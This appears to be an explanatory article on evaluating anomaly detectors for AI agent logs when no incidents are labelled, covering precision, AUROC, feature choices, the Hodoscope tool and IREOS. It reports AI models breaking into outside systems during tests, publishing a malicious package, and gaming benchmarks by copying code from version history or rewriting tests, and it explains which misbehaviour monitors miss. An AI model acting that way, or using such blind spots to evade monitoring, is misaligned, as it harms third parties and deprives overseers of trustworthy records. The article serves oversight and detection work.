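# Evaluating anomaly detectors for AI agent logs when no incidents have been labelled

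## What can and cannot be measured without known incidents

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, opening files and sending messages, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. Organisations that run agents log this activity, but a large deployment produces far more logs than staff can read. Staff can use an anomaly detector to choose which records to read. The detector scores each record by how unusual it is, and it does not require examples of misbehaviour.

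The most important thing to know about an anomaly detector for agent logs is how much misbehaviour it catches. Evaluators usually measure this by comparing the detector's output with a list of known cases, but most operators of agents have no such list. Without one, evaluators can't measure how much the detector catches, though they can still measure some other useful quantities.

A session is one run of an agent on one task, including all its recorded messages, tool calls and results. An incident is a session in which the agent did something its operator would want to know about and stop, whether or not anyone noticed.

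### From log to flag

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies of how developers record and analyse agent activity. A typical log contains structured data (identifiers, timings, which call led to which) and a lot of free text, such as user questions, retrieved documents and the model's own messages. Most logging systems keep the inputs and outputs of each operation. Fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions that governed its actions, so a log may show that an agent opened a customer's file but not whether it was allowed to. Cost further limits what gets kept. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, use the example of a bank whose agents sign up clients. They argue that keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical, and that several companies hold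 the data and do not share them.

The detector reduces each session in the surviving log data to features, such as the number or order of the agent's tool calls, and compares them with the features of other sessions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) describes the general form of a detector, which takes a set of data points and gives each one a score, with higher scores for more anomalous points. The score need not be a probability. The operator picks a threshold and flags every session that scores above it for review.

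A rule, by contrast, matches a pattern that someone wrote down in advance. An AI judge, which is a language model that reads the session, also has to be told what to look for. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, using both methods. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this pass had escalated. This design is sensible for a known kind of failure, but the first pass would drop a session in which an agent corrupted a local file and showed no sign of internet access.

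Language-model judges are also slower. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that they reach an F1 score (a single figure combining the share of incidents caught with the share of flags that are right) of up to 0.95, with a delay of 556 to 734 milliseconds. The paper's own small detector reaches 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic benchmarks in 32 milliseconds. The paper describes the judges as too slow for real-time use, but speed matters less for a monthly review. If those delays held for real sessions, a judge could work through a million sessions, one after another, in six to nine days. It would still need a description of the trouble to look for, however, and Srikumar and Nguyen defend monitoring as the safeguard against failures that nobody predicted.

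### Why the labels are missing

A label here is a reliable record of whether a session was an incident. Labels are hard to get because incidents are rare. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) points out that experts have to build the ground truth by hand and must go through very large data sets to collect enough anomalies. Anthropic's first review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. A seventh run came to light in August. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same seven runs and no other case of similar or worse severity, or about one in 69 million. Both figures depend on which transcripts were included and count only the incidents that the search found, so neither can be taken as the general rate of incidents.

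Some kinds of incident have no label because nobody has thought of them. Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Intrusion detection, an older field, has the same problem. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that comparing systems may require an estimate of how common unknown attacks are, but it is unclear where a firm would get that estimate.

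Treating every session without a complaint against it as harmless can mislabel real incidents. One of Anthropic's seven runs dated from January 2026 but was found only in August, because the first search had missed the set of transcripts that contained it. Of the three organisations in the first disclosure, the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anyone who had used "no report" as a label before the reviews began would have labelled all seven runs harmless and counted a detector's flags on them as false positives.

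Researchers who lack labelled incidents often create faulty runs themselves. *TrajAD* (2026) reports a lack of data sets that contrast normal agent runs with anomalous ones, and alters correct runs to produce faulty ones. The resulting labels are reliable for the faults the researchers thought to introduce.

### The measures, on a worked example

Suppose a firm logs 1,000,000 sessions a month. Its detector flags the 2,000 with the highest scores, and its reviewers can read 5,000. Suppose also that 20 of the million sessions are incidents and that the detector flags 16 of them. The firm does not know the 20 or the 16, which are assumed here for the arithmetic.

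| | Incident | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 1,984 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 997,996 | 998,000 |
| Total | 20 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of real incidents that the detector flags:

recall = flagged incidents / all incidents = 16 / 20 = 80%

Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are real incidents:

precision = flagged incidents / all flagged sessions = 16 / 2,000 = 0.8%

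The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that the detector flags:

false positive rate = flagged harmless sessions / all harmless sessions = 1,984 / 999,980 ≈ 0.2%

All three depend on where the operator sets the threshold. Two other common measures grade the whole ranking. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen incident gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session, with ties counting half:

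AUROC = P(incident score > harmless score) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Average precision starts at the top of the ranking and works down, notes the precision at each point where an incident turns up, and averages those values. If there are n incidents and the k-th of them sits at rank R(k), then

average precision = (1/n) × [1/R(1) + 2/R(2) + … + n/R(n)]

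A perfect ranking again scores 1, but a random ranking scores roughly the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that are incidents. Here the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.00002.

AUROC and average precision can disagree badly when incidents are rare. If the 16 flagged incidents are spread evenly through the top 2,000 sessions, one every 125 places, and the four missed ones are at ranks 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000, AUROC is 0.949 and average precision is 0.006. If the 16 are instead at the very top and the four stay where they are, average precision rises to 0.80, but AUROC rises only to 0.950. The second ranking is much better for a reviewer who starts at the top, because the first 16 sessions are all incidents.

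All of these formulas require knowing which sessions are incidents. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) remarks that researchers use AUROC (which the paper calls AUC) "without any hesitation" even in unsupervised settings, where no real second class exists. An AUROC reported for a detector on an unlabelled log must therefore come from another data set or from stand-in labels, and an evaluator should ask which.

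### Why precision is so low

A detector that catches 80% of incidents and disturbs only one harmless session in 500 sounds excellent, yet more than 99% of its flags are false. The reason is the base rate. Bayes' rule gives the relation, with b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

precision = b × r / [b × r + (1 − b) × f]

When b is tiny, false alarms far outnumber detected incidents even if the detector flags a very small share of harmless sessions. Axelsson made this argument about systems that watch computer networks for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits their performance. In the example, too, raising recall from 80% to 100% with the same 2,000 flags lifts precision only from 0.8% to 1%. For half the flags to be real at 80% recall, the detector could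 raise only 16 false ones, a false positive rate of 0.0016%. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Erbacher finds that people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low the false alarm rate must be. He recalls that the data-mining detectors of Axelsson's day proved unworkable because they could not get that rate below about one in a thousand, which is half the rate in the example.

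The firm's detector may still be useful despite its 0.8% precision. Reviewers can read all 2,000 flagged sessions and have time for 3,000 more. On average, they read 125 flagged sessions per incident, compared with 50,000 if they picked sessions at random. Whether 0.8% is acceptable depends on how many sessions the firm can review and how much an incident costs it.

### What the firm can see

Without a single label, the firm knows that it flagged 2,000 sessions out of 1,000,000, a flag rate of 0.2%. This nearly settles the false positive rate. Every flag falls either on an incident or on a harmless session, so with q for the flag rate

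q = b × r + (1 − b) × f, and therefore f = (q − b × r) / (1 − b)

If b is very small, f is close to q whatever the recall is. In the table, the numbers of incidents (20) and flags (2,000) are fixed, and only the number of incidents the detector catches varies.

| Incidents flagged | Sessions flagged | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.2000% |
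| 16 of 20 | 2,000 | 80% | 0.8% | 0.1984% |
| 20 of 20 | 2,000 | 100% | 1% | 0.1980% |

A useless detector and a perfect one can flag the same number of sessions, with false positive rates that differ by only 0.002 percentage points. If a vendor advertises a false positive rate of 0.2% on a firm's own unlabelled logs, the firm learns little beyond where the threshold is set. The firm also can't use the number of flags to choose between two detectors that each flag 2,000 sessions. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) calls that choice "notoriously difficult" without labelled validation data.

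The estimate of the false positive rate assumes that incidents are rare, which cannot be confirmed from the number of flags. Suppose the agents skipped a required identity check in 50,000 of the million sessions. The false positive rate could then be anywhere from zero to 0.21%, and recall could be at most 4%, because only 2,000 sessions were flagged. The upper limit on the false positive rate is nearly the same as when incidents are rare, so "at most about 0.2%" is reasonable in both cases.

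Reviewers can estimate precision by reading the flagged sessions. Recall also depends on how many incidents the detector missed among the 998,000 sessions below the threshold, which reading the flagged sessions can't show. A random sample of the unflagged sessions can give an upper bound on the number of missed incidents, but reviewers who can read only 3,000 more sessions would cover just 0.3% of the unflagged ones.

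### Unusual, harmful, recognisable

Evaluators often confuse three questions: whether a session is unusual, whether it is an incident, and whether a reviewer would recognise it as one. The detector's score is direct evidence only about whether the session is unusual. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* distinguishes outliers from anomalies, which it defines as points generated by a different process, and recommends building test data from two such processes so that researchers can check how far the two properties coincide. In agent logs, a session can easily have one property without the other. An agent that performs the firm's yearly database migration, with hundreds of tool calls in an order no other session shares, will score high despite having done nothing wrong. The 50,000 skipped identity checks would be incidents, but they are so common that the detector could well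 score them as normal.

The word "anomaly" adds to the confusion because it doesn't always mean a rare event. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, define an anomaly as any event that disrupts an agent's task or prevents its effective completion. This includes invented facts and malformed tool calls, however common they are. They also describe an agent that fails to diagnose a technical fault because it stops too early, although its run shows no visible irregularity. A detector trained to detect rare events may find little evidence of that failure.

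A monitor or a human reviewer can also examine an incident without recognising it as one. In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic later tested new AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed this case because the reasoning led them to accept that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also revised its own assessment of the first three incidents. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but after closer study it concluded that the models had reasoned with bias and acted recklessly. In the bank that Srikumar and Nguyen describe, a reviewer has to decide whether an agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory, which requires more than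 skill at sorting alerts.

Reviewers who fail to recognise incidents also distort the measurements. Suppose the firm's reviewers read all 2,000 flagged sessions and recognise 12 of the 16 incidents among them. The firm will report a precision of 0.6% instead of the true 0.8%, and it will know about 60% of its incidents although the detector flagged 80%. It will also record the other four incidents as false alarms. If it later uses those records as labels, it will count correct flags as errors.

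## Choosing the records, features and comparison group

Before running any detector, the evaluator has to decide what counts as one record, which features describe it, and which other records to compare it with. These choices can make the same session look ordinary or strange. For example, a session in which an agent runs a company's yearly database migration stands out among a month's million sessions, but it may look typical next to the migrations of earlier years.

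### The unit: action, session or group

A record can be a single action (one tool call with its result), a whole session, or a group of sessions, but the log limits the choice. In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues distinguish logging that links the steps of a run, logging of individual calls to models and tools, and logging of messages between agents. A firm that logs only individual calls, with nothing to link them, can score actions but not sessions.

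Scoring individual actions suits incidents that consist of one bad command among many harmless ones. Suppose 49 of a session's 50 actions have an anomaly score of 1 and the other has a score of 10. The session's average is 1.18, close to that of a harmless session, but its maximum is 10. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, score a session by its maximum, reasoning that a run is only as normal as its least normal step, but they report that other ways of combining the step scores did better on most of their data sets. Longer sessions are more likely to contain a high score by chance. If one harmless action in 1,000 scores high, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one high score is 1% in a harmless session of 10 actions and 39% in one of 500.

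Some incidents are visible only when several actions are examined together. Reading a customer's file and sending an email are each routine, but an agent that sends an email right after reading a file may be leaking the file. Other incidents are visible only across several sessions. If 50 agents each export 20 customer records, a reviewer has to look at their sessions together to see that 1,000 records have left the firm.

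The unit also changes what reviewers receive. If the firm's sessions average 30 actions, it has 30 million actions a month, and flagging the top 0.2% would give reviewers 60,000 actions. That is about as much text as 2,000 whole sessions, but the actions could come from 60,000 different sessions, and reviewers often need the surrounding steps to judge an action.

### The features: counts, sequences and text

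The simplest features are counts, such as how many tool calls the agent made, how many returned errors and how long the session took. They are quick to compute and easy to explain to a reviewer, but they don't capture the order of events. An agent that deletes a folder and then runs the backup has the same counts as one that runs the backup first.

Sequence features record the order of an agent's actions. To build them, the evaluator has to sort the actions into types, and the number of types matters. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, extracted action sequences from twelve public data sets. Even with the commands of the coding agent SWE-agent sorted into 24 types, 82% of its 2,000 sessions followed a sequence that occurred only once. A detector that flagged every new sequence would flag most of that log. Shorter pieces, such as pairs of consecutive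 actions, recur far more often. But types that are too broad lose information. On four data sets, recording only who sent each message left three types or fewer, and the AUROC for predicting task failure fell by 0.05 to 0.20.

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings can separate actions that use the same tool, such as an email to a customer and an email to a competitor. They also reflect the topic of the task and the style of whoever is talking to the agent. Naagarajan and Streif tried a text-based detector on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Its AUROC for failed sessions fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when they replaced the language model that played the customer. Much of the detector's apparent accuracy therefore came from the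 customer's side of the conversation.

### The comparison group

Suppose the 50,000 sessions with a skipped identity check all came from a new version of the firm's agent, which ran 100,000 of the month's million sessions. Across the whole log, one session in 20 skips the check, and a detector may well treat that as normal. Comparing the two versions makes the fault obvious, because half of the new version's sessions skip the check and none of the old version's do. The comparison would not reveal the fault if both versions skipped the check equally often.

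The evaluator can also compare one model's sessions on different tasks, this month's sessions with last month's, or new sessions with ones that succeeded. Each choice assumes that the comparison group is free of the fault the detector should find. But last month's sessions may contain the same fault, and an agent may have succeeded by cheating.

Groups can also be too similar on the chosen features. Cho and colleagues used sessions from four language models on the same customer-service tasks to build one map of which activities can follow which. Every model's sessions followed this map from start to finish. The models differed mainly in how often they took each step, so an evaluator who compared only which steps occurred would have found almost no difference between them.

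### How common detectors compute a score

A detector can score a record once the evaluator has turned it into a list of numbers. Common detectors differ in what they score as unusual. Suppose the only two features are the number of files a session reads and the number it writes, and most sessions read up to 60 files and write about half as many.

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a session from the others. The method draws a random sample of sessions, often 256. It picks one feature at random and cuts the sample in two at a random value between the lowest and the highest. It then cuts each part again in the same way until every session stands alone. The number of cuts on the way to a session is the session's depth. Sessions outside the sample follow the same cuts. The method repeats this with many samples, typically 100, and averages the depths:

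score = 2^(−average depth / c(n)), where c(n) = 2 × [1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)] − 2(n − 1)/n

Here n is the sample size, and c(n) is the expected average depth, about 10.2 for a sample of 256. A session that reads 400 files and writes 200 might be separated from the rest after four cuts on average, which gives it a score of 0.76. A session with an average depth of 10.2 scores 0.5.

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded a session's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. For each session p, the method finds the k nearest sessions, with k often set to 20. It measures the distance from p to each neighbour o, but it never counts this as shorter than the distance from o to o's own k-th neighbour, so that near-duplicates don't produce extreme values:

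reach(p, o) = the larger of distance(p, o) and distance(o, k-th neighbour of o)

density(p) = 1 / average reach from p to its k neighbours

LOF(p) = average density of the k neighbours / density(p)

If a session's average reach is 6 and each neighbour's is 2, the session's LOF is 3. A value near 1 means the session is about as crowded as its neighbours. The 50,000 sessions with a skipped check would mostly be one another's neighbours, so they would score about 1. LOF uses distances, so a feature in small units, such as a duration in milliseconds, can outweigh the others unless the evaluator rescales it.

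A reconstruction-based detector learns to compress records and restore them, and scores each record by how far the restored copy is from the original. Evaluators usually build one with principal component analysis or with an autoencoder, a neural network that passes its input through a narrow layer. The detector could compress the two file counts into one number, the session's position along the line where writes are half of reads. A session with 40 reads and 20 writes lies on that line, so the detector restores it exactly, with an error of 0. It restores a session with 10 reads and 30 writes as 20 reads and 10 writes, so the squared error is (10 − 20)² + (30 − 10)² = 500. The session with 400 reads and 200 writes also has an error of 0, although the isolation forest gives it a high score.

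For sequences, a detector can predict the next step instead of restoring the record. Cho and colleagues estimate from past sessions how likely each activity is after the one before it, and average the surprise over the T steps of a session:

surprise = −(1/T) × sum over the steps of log₂ P(activity | previous activity)

A step with a probability of one half adds 1 bit to the total surprise, and a step with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits. Surprise and LOF are on different scales, so a surprise of 3 bits can't be compared with an LOF of 3.

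### Hodoscope: comparing groups of actions

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that scores actions instead of sessions, uses text embeddings as features, and looks for actions that are more common in one group of sessions than in others. The tool ranks actions for a person to read but does not classify them as harmful or harmless.

A language model first summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. Its instructions are to leave out the names of projects, files and functions and to report failed actions as failures. Two agents' searches for a function in different codebases should therefore get nearly the same summary. Without this step, actions would cluster by project. Zhong and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 19 hand-picked examples, none of which involved cheating.

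An embedding model then turns each summary into 3,072 numbers, and t-SNE uses these to place the actions on a flat map where similar ones tend to lie close together. The tool temporarily duplicates actions from smaller groups while drawing the map so that large groups don't dominate it.

Next, the tool estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, by placing a smooth bump on every action and adding the bumps up. For a group g among K groups, the density difference at a point p is:

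difference(g, p) = density of g at p − average density of the other K − 1 groups at p

If three groups have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 at one point, the difference for the first is 0.30 minus the mean of the other two, or 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. The tool colours regions with large differences red, and a reviewer can click on an action there to read the original. Zhong and colleagues call the colouring a visual guide and not a statistical test, so it doesn't show how likely it is that a difference arose by chance.

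For reviewers who want a fixed reading order, the tool converts each action's density difference into a weight, which is higher where the group is over-represented. The first action on the list is the one with the highest weight. Each later choice maximises

weight × distance to the nearest action already on the list

The distance term keeps the list from filling up with 20 copies of the same behaviour.

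### What Hodoscope found

Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on three testbeds with over 63,000 actions in total. They made the new discovery on Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from a software library and asks agents to rewrite it. Comparing 15 models, they noticed a cluster of actions in which MiniMax-M2.5 searched the project's version history. The benchmark's makers had left the original code in that history, and the agent was copying it. After the maintainers fixed this, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a set of 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer tasks and the others two fewer each, and variation between runs could explain part of the smaller drops.

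The other two testbeds contained previously reported exploits. ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating, and Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the ordinary versions. The map showed separate clusters for rewriting tests, adding special cases and keeping hidden variables to satisfy a test. In the third testbed, the model iQuest-Coder-V1 had looked up future fixes in the version history while solving tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Each investigation took less than 10 minutes of reading and no more than 12 actions.

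Zhong and colleagues measured the saving in effort by counting how many actions a reviewer would read, in the tool's order, before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour. They repeated the count ten times, each time on a random half of the actions, and removed parts of the tool to see which mattered. The table gives the average rank of the first confirmed misbehaviour, where lower is better.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
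|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, fitted to the other groups | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Summaries mattered most on the SWE-bench tasks, where leaving them out moved the first hit from rank 3 to rank 31. Comparing groups made a clear difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the result without the comparison varied widely (62, with a standard deviation of 72). On the other two testbeds, the exploit was common enough within its own group that density alone ranked it near the top.

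Zhong and colleagues used HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method, to rank actions by how poorly they fitted the other groups' clusters. On the SWE-bench tasks it did worse than reading in random order, even though they had used the answers to help choose its settings. Their explanation is that HDBSCAN can't distinguish a one-off oddity from a behaviour that one group repeats, whereas Hodoscope favours the repeated behaviour.

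These ranks overstate how quickly a reviewer would find something unknown. Zhong and colleagues identified the hits with rules written for misbehaviour they already knew about, such as editing a test file or running a command that displays the version history. They note that these rigid rules may miss an earlier hit of another kind. But on the SWE-bench tasks, the rule counted every command that displays the version history, and some of those could have been legitimate. The ranks also cover only the group that contained the exploit. A reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 models on Commit0 to suspect might have to read several lists.

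The misbehaviour was also far more common than the firm's incidents. It made up 17.3% of the target group's actions on Commit0, 3.3% on the SWE-bench tasks and 1.1% on ImpossibleBench. With 20 incidents in a million sessions, someone reading in random order would expect to find the first after about 47,600 sessions. The full tool's best result, a 23-fold improvement on ImpossibleBench, would still leave about 2,070 to read. The firm has little reason to expect that improvement, because Zhong and colleagues warn that a misbehaviour confined to very few sessions may form no visible cluster. They also say that the method needs at least two groups to compare, that it loses its advantage when all groups misbehave equally, and that many distinctive clusters reflect harmless differences in working style.

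Summarising and embedding the 11,855 actions of the SWE-bench testbed cost about $35. At that rate, processing the firm's 30 million monthly actions would cost about $89,000 a month. The firm could reduce this by using cheaper models, which performed about as well, or by processing only a sample.

Once a reviewer has identified a new kind of misbehaviour, an AI judge can look for more of it. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the history searches, it described the search as "a routine investigation step", but it identified the problem after they explained the exploit. However, examples can make a capable judge perform worse. Six examples from ImpossibleBench raised the AUROC of the older model GPT-4o-mini from 0.619 to 0.684 but lowered that of GPT-5.4-mini from 0.967 to 0.926.

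### Do unusual sessions fail more often?

Studies with labelled outcomes can test whether unusual sessions are more likely to go wrong. Cho and colleagues built an automaton for each data set, with one state for each activity and an arrow wherever one activity had directly followed another. They dropped most arrows seen only once. Failed sessions mostly contained the same transitions as successful ones, and the share of a session's steps that the automaton could follow predicted failure no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50).

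A composite score did better. It combined the steps that the automaton couldn't follow with the time spent in each state, the session's final state, the amount of looping and the session's length. Without using labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.747 on SWE-agent and 0.653 on SWE-smith, another set of coding sessions. On SWE-agent, the ten top-ranked sessions had all failed, but 84.3% of the whole set had failed too, so ten sessions picked at random would all be failures about 18% of the time. On SWE-smith, where about a quarter of sessions failed, only two of the top ten were failures. The paper's higher figures, up to 0.941, come from classifiers trained on labelled outcomes, as does its 0.894 on ATBench, its only data set with safety labels.

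The same feature can also be associated with failure on one task and success on another. Failed SWE-agent sessions looped about twice as often as successful ones (54.8 loops against 25.3). On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, successful sessions looped more than failed ones (9.9 against 6.4). A detector that treats looping as suspicious would rank the WebArena sessions worse than chance.

Naagarajan and Streif found the same instability in a simpler feature. They tested several detectors on 660 τ-bench sessions, using the 64 successful sessions as the comparison group. Transcript length alone gave an AUROC of 0.740 on the airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer, but 0.456 on the retail tasks, where failing sessions were slightly shorter. Over both domains, the number of steps reached 0.716. Two more elaborate detectors scored lower, one based on repeated calls and repeated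 text (0.670) and the other on unusual tool transitions (0.619). An evaluator should therefore compare any complicated detector with session length before concluding that it works.

Most failures in that study were omissions, in which the agent stopped before finishing and raised no error. In one airline session, the agent reasoned, looked up the customer's details, reasoned again and transferred the customer to a human without making the required change to the reservation. Every logged step is ordinary and the closing message is polite. The error is a missing action, which leaves no record for a detector to score. An agent that gives up early also has little chance to repeat itself. The part of the loop detector that counts repeated calls gave a score above zero to only 27.2% of the failed sessions, compared with 14.1% of the successful ones.

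An evaluator can make an omission visible by turning the expected action into a feature. For example, if the firm counts identity checks per session, a session that skipped the check will have a count of zero. This works only if someone knows in advance that the check matters.

Naagarajan and Streif recorded the numbers that the agent's neural network computes just before each action and measured how far these lay from the average for successful sessions. This distance was the best single signal they tested, with an AUROC of 0.787, but it reached only 0.624 on failures in which no tool had returned an error. Calculating it requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a model from another company usually lacks.

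Even this detector produced mostly false alarms. At a threshold that flagged 10% of successful sessions, its precision was 0.25 if 5% of sessions failed and 0.06 if 1% did. Both figures imply a recall of about 63%. With 20 incidents in a million sessions, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce about 100,000 flags, of which 13 would be incidents. The firm's reviewers can read only 5,000 sessions.

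Apart from ATBench, these results concern task failure, which is different from an incident. An agent that hands a difficult customer to a human may fail its task on τ-bench without doing anything its operator would want to stop. On Commit0, sessions in which agents copied the missing code counted as successes, so an evaluator who used successful sessions as the comparison group would have treated the cheating as normal. An AUROC for task failure is therefore weak evidence of how many incidents the same detector would catch.

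The table sets out the main choices.

| Choice | What it makes visible | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit:** action | One bad command in a long session | Harm that comes from a combination of ordinary steps |
| **Unit:** session | Odd combinations and orders of steps | A single bad step, if the score is an average; activity spread over many sessions |
| **Unit:** group of sessions | Shared habits and coordinated activity | Which session is responsible; incidents in only one or two sessions |
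| **Features:** counts | Extreme length, cost or error rates | The order and content of actions |
| **Features:** tool sequences | Unusual transitions and loops | Harmful content in a normal order of steps; most omissions |
| **Features:** text embeddings | Unusual content or purpose | Differences in behaviour, when topic or the user's style dominates |
| **Comparison:** the whole log | Sessions unlike nearly all others | Common faults; faults that are unusual only for one task or model |
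| **Comparison:** other models on the same task | Habits peculiar to one model | Faults that all the models share |
| **Comparison:** the same model on other tasks | Exploits that one task makes possible | Faults that the model shows on every task |
| **Comparison:** an earlier period | Changes after an update | Faults that were already present |
| **Comparison:** successful sessions | Departures from the usual way of finishing a task | Cheating that counted as success |

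## Measures computed from one detector's scores

An internal validity measure is meant to estimate a detector's quality from only the data and the detectors' scores. Some of these measures are based on how well a detector agrees with other detectors. The others are computed for each detector separately and rely on an assumption about what incidents look like in place of the missing labels.

Evaluators want such a measure because a detector's settings can greatly affect its accuracy. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2025), in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, ran ten detectors for graph data under many settings. The drop in AUROC from the best setting to the worst averaged 7.3% for the least sensitive detector and 30% for the most sensitive. They also found that researchers often choose settings using the test labels, which a firm with an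 unlabelled log can't do.

### IREOS

IREOS (Internal, Relative Evaluation of Outlier Solutions) assumes that an outlier is easier to separate from the other records than an ordinary record is. Marques, Campello and colleagues designed it for detectors that output only a list of outliers (*On the internal evaluation of unsupervised outlier detection*, 2015) and later extended it to detectors that score every record (*Internal Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, 2020).

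The evaluator trains a classifier to tell one session apart from all the others. The classifier draws a boundary and gives a number p between 0 and 1, which is higher the more clearly the session lies on its own side. A session far from the rest gets a high p, while one closely surrounded by others gets a low p because the boundary has to curve tightly around it.

How sharply the boundary can curve depends on the kernel, a function that turns the distance between two records into a similarity:

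similarity(x, y) = exp(−γ × distance(x, y)²)

As γ increases, the kernel narrows and the boundary changes from almost straight to one that can wrap around a single record. The evaluator tries a range of values instead of picking one, from 0 up to the γ at which the classifier can separate every record that any of the compared detectors scores as a likely outlier. The upper limit therefore depends on which detectors are compared, so IREOS values from different evaluations aren't comparable.

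IREOS is a weighted average:

IREOS = sum of w(j) × p(j) over all sessions / sum of w(j) over all sessions

Here p(j) is session j's average p over the range of γ, and w(j) is the detector's score for that session, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The rescaling pushes the scores of ordinary sessions towards 0, because a million small scores could otherwise outweigh the few large ones. If two sessions have separabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, a detector that weights them 1 and 0.75 gets (0.9 + 0.45) / 1.75 = 0.77, and one that swaps the weights gets 0.73.

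Similar outliers can make one another harder to detect. If an agent attempts the same forbidden export in ten sessions, each session has nine close neighbours, which makes them all hard for the classifier to separate. Isolation forests have a related weakness. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) proves that, for records along a line, the gap a forest needs to detect a whole group of outliers grows with the square of the group's size.

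IREOS deals with such groups through a maximum clump size m, the largest group of similar records that the evaluator would still call outliers. While the classifier separates one session, its penalty for putting another session j on the wrong side is

cost(j) = C × (1/m)^w(j)

where C is a large constant. With m = 1, every session costs C. With m = 10, a session of weight 1 costs only a tenth of that, so ten high-scoring neighbours get in the way no more than one ordinary neighbour does.

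Marques and colleagues say that this setting, m, is not critical, and on most of their data sets the results were similar whatever its value. On a few, it determined whether IREOS selected a good ranking. From ten candidate rankings of the Isolet data set, IREOS selected the worst, with an AUROC of 0.116, when m was 1, and a perfect one when m was larger. On the Parkinson data set, it selected a perfect ranking with smaller values of m, but one with an AUROC of 0.51 when m was the true number of outliers. Marques and colleagues' general-purpose formula for m, the square root of 5% of the number of records, gives 224 for the firm's million sessions.

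Random scores also produce a positive IREOS, because every record is separable to some degree. The adjusted version subtracts the value expected from random scores:

adjusted IREOS = (IREOS − expected value) / (1 − expected value)

A random detector now scores about 0, and the maximum is still 1. A value well above 0 shows that the detector gives high scores to records that are easier to separate than most, but those records may not be incidents.

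The calculation is slow because it needs a classifier for every session and every value of γ, and the time to train one grows with the cube of the number of records. For one detector on Annthyroid, a data set of about 6,900 records, Marques and colleagues report 2,349 hours on a single processor core. They cut this to four minutes by trying fewer values of γ, skipping sessions with zero weight and training each classifier on only the session's 250 nearest neighbours, which changed the result by only 0.003. If the time for this faster version grew in proportion to the number of sessions, the firm would need about 10 hours per detector at Annthyroid's rate, but 47 days at the rate of InternetAds, the slowest data set. The firm could split the work across many machines.

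Because IREOS is a weighted average, a detector can also get the highest possible value by giving a weight of 1 to the single most separable record and 0 to all the others. Marques and colleagues think this matters little in practice because nobody designs detectors to fool the index. But in their own tests on the Glass data set, IREOS selected an ordinary detector that had given a score above zero to only 8 of 214 records. Its AUROC was 0.539, while the best candidate's was 0.904. An evaluator who uses IREOS should check how many sessions have a weight above zero.

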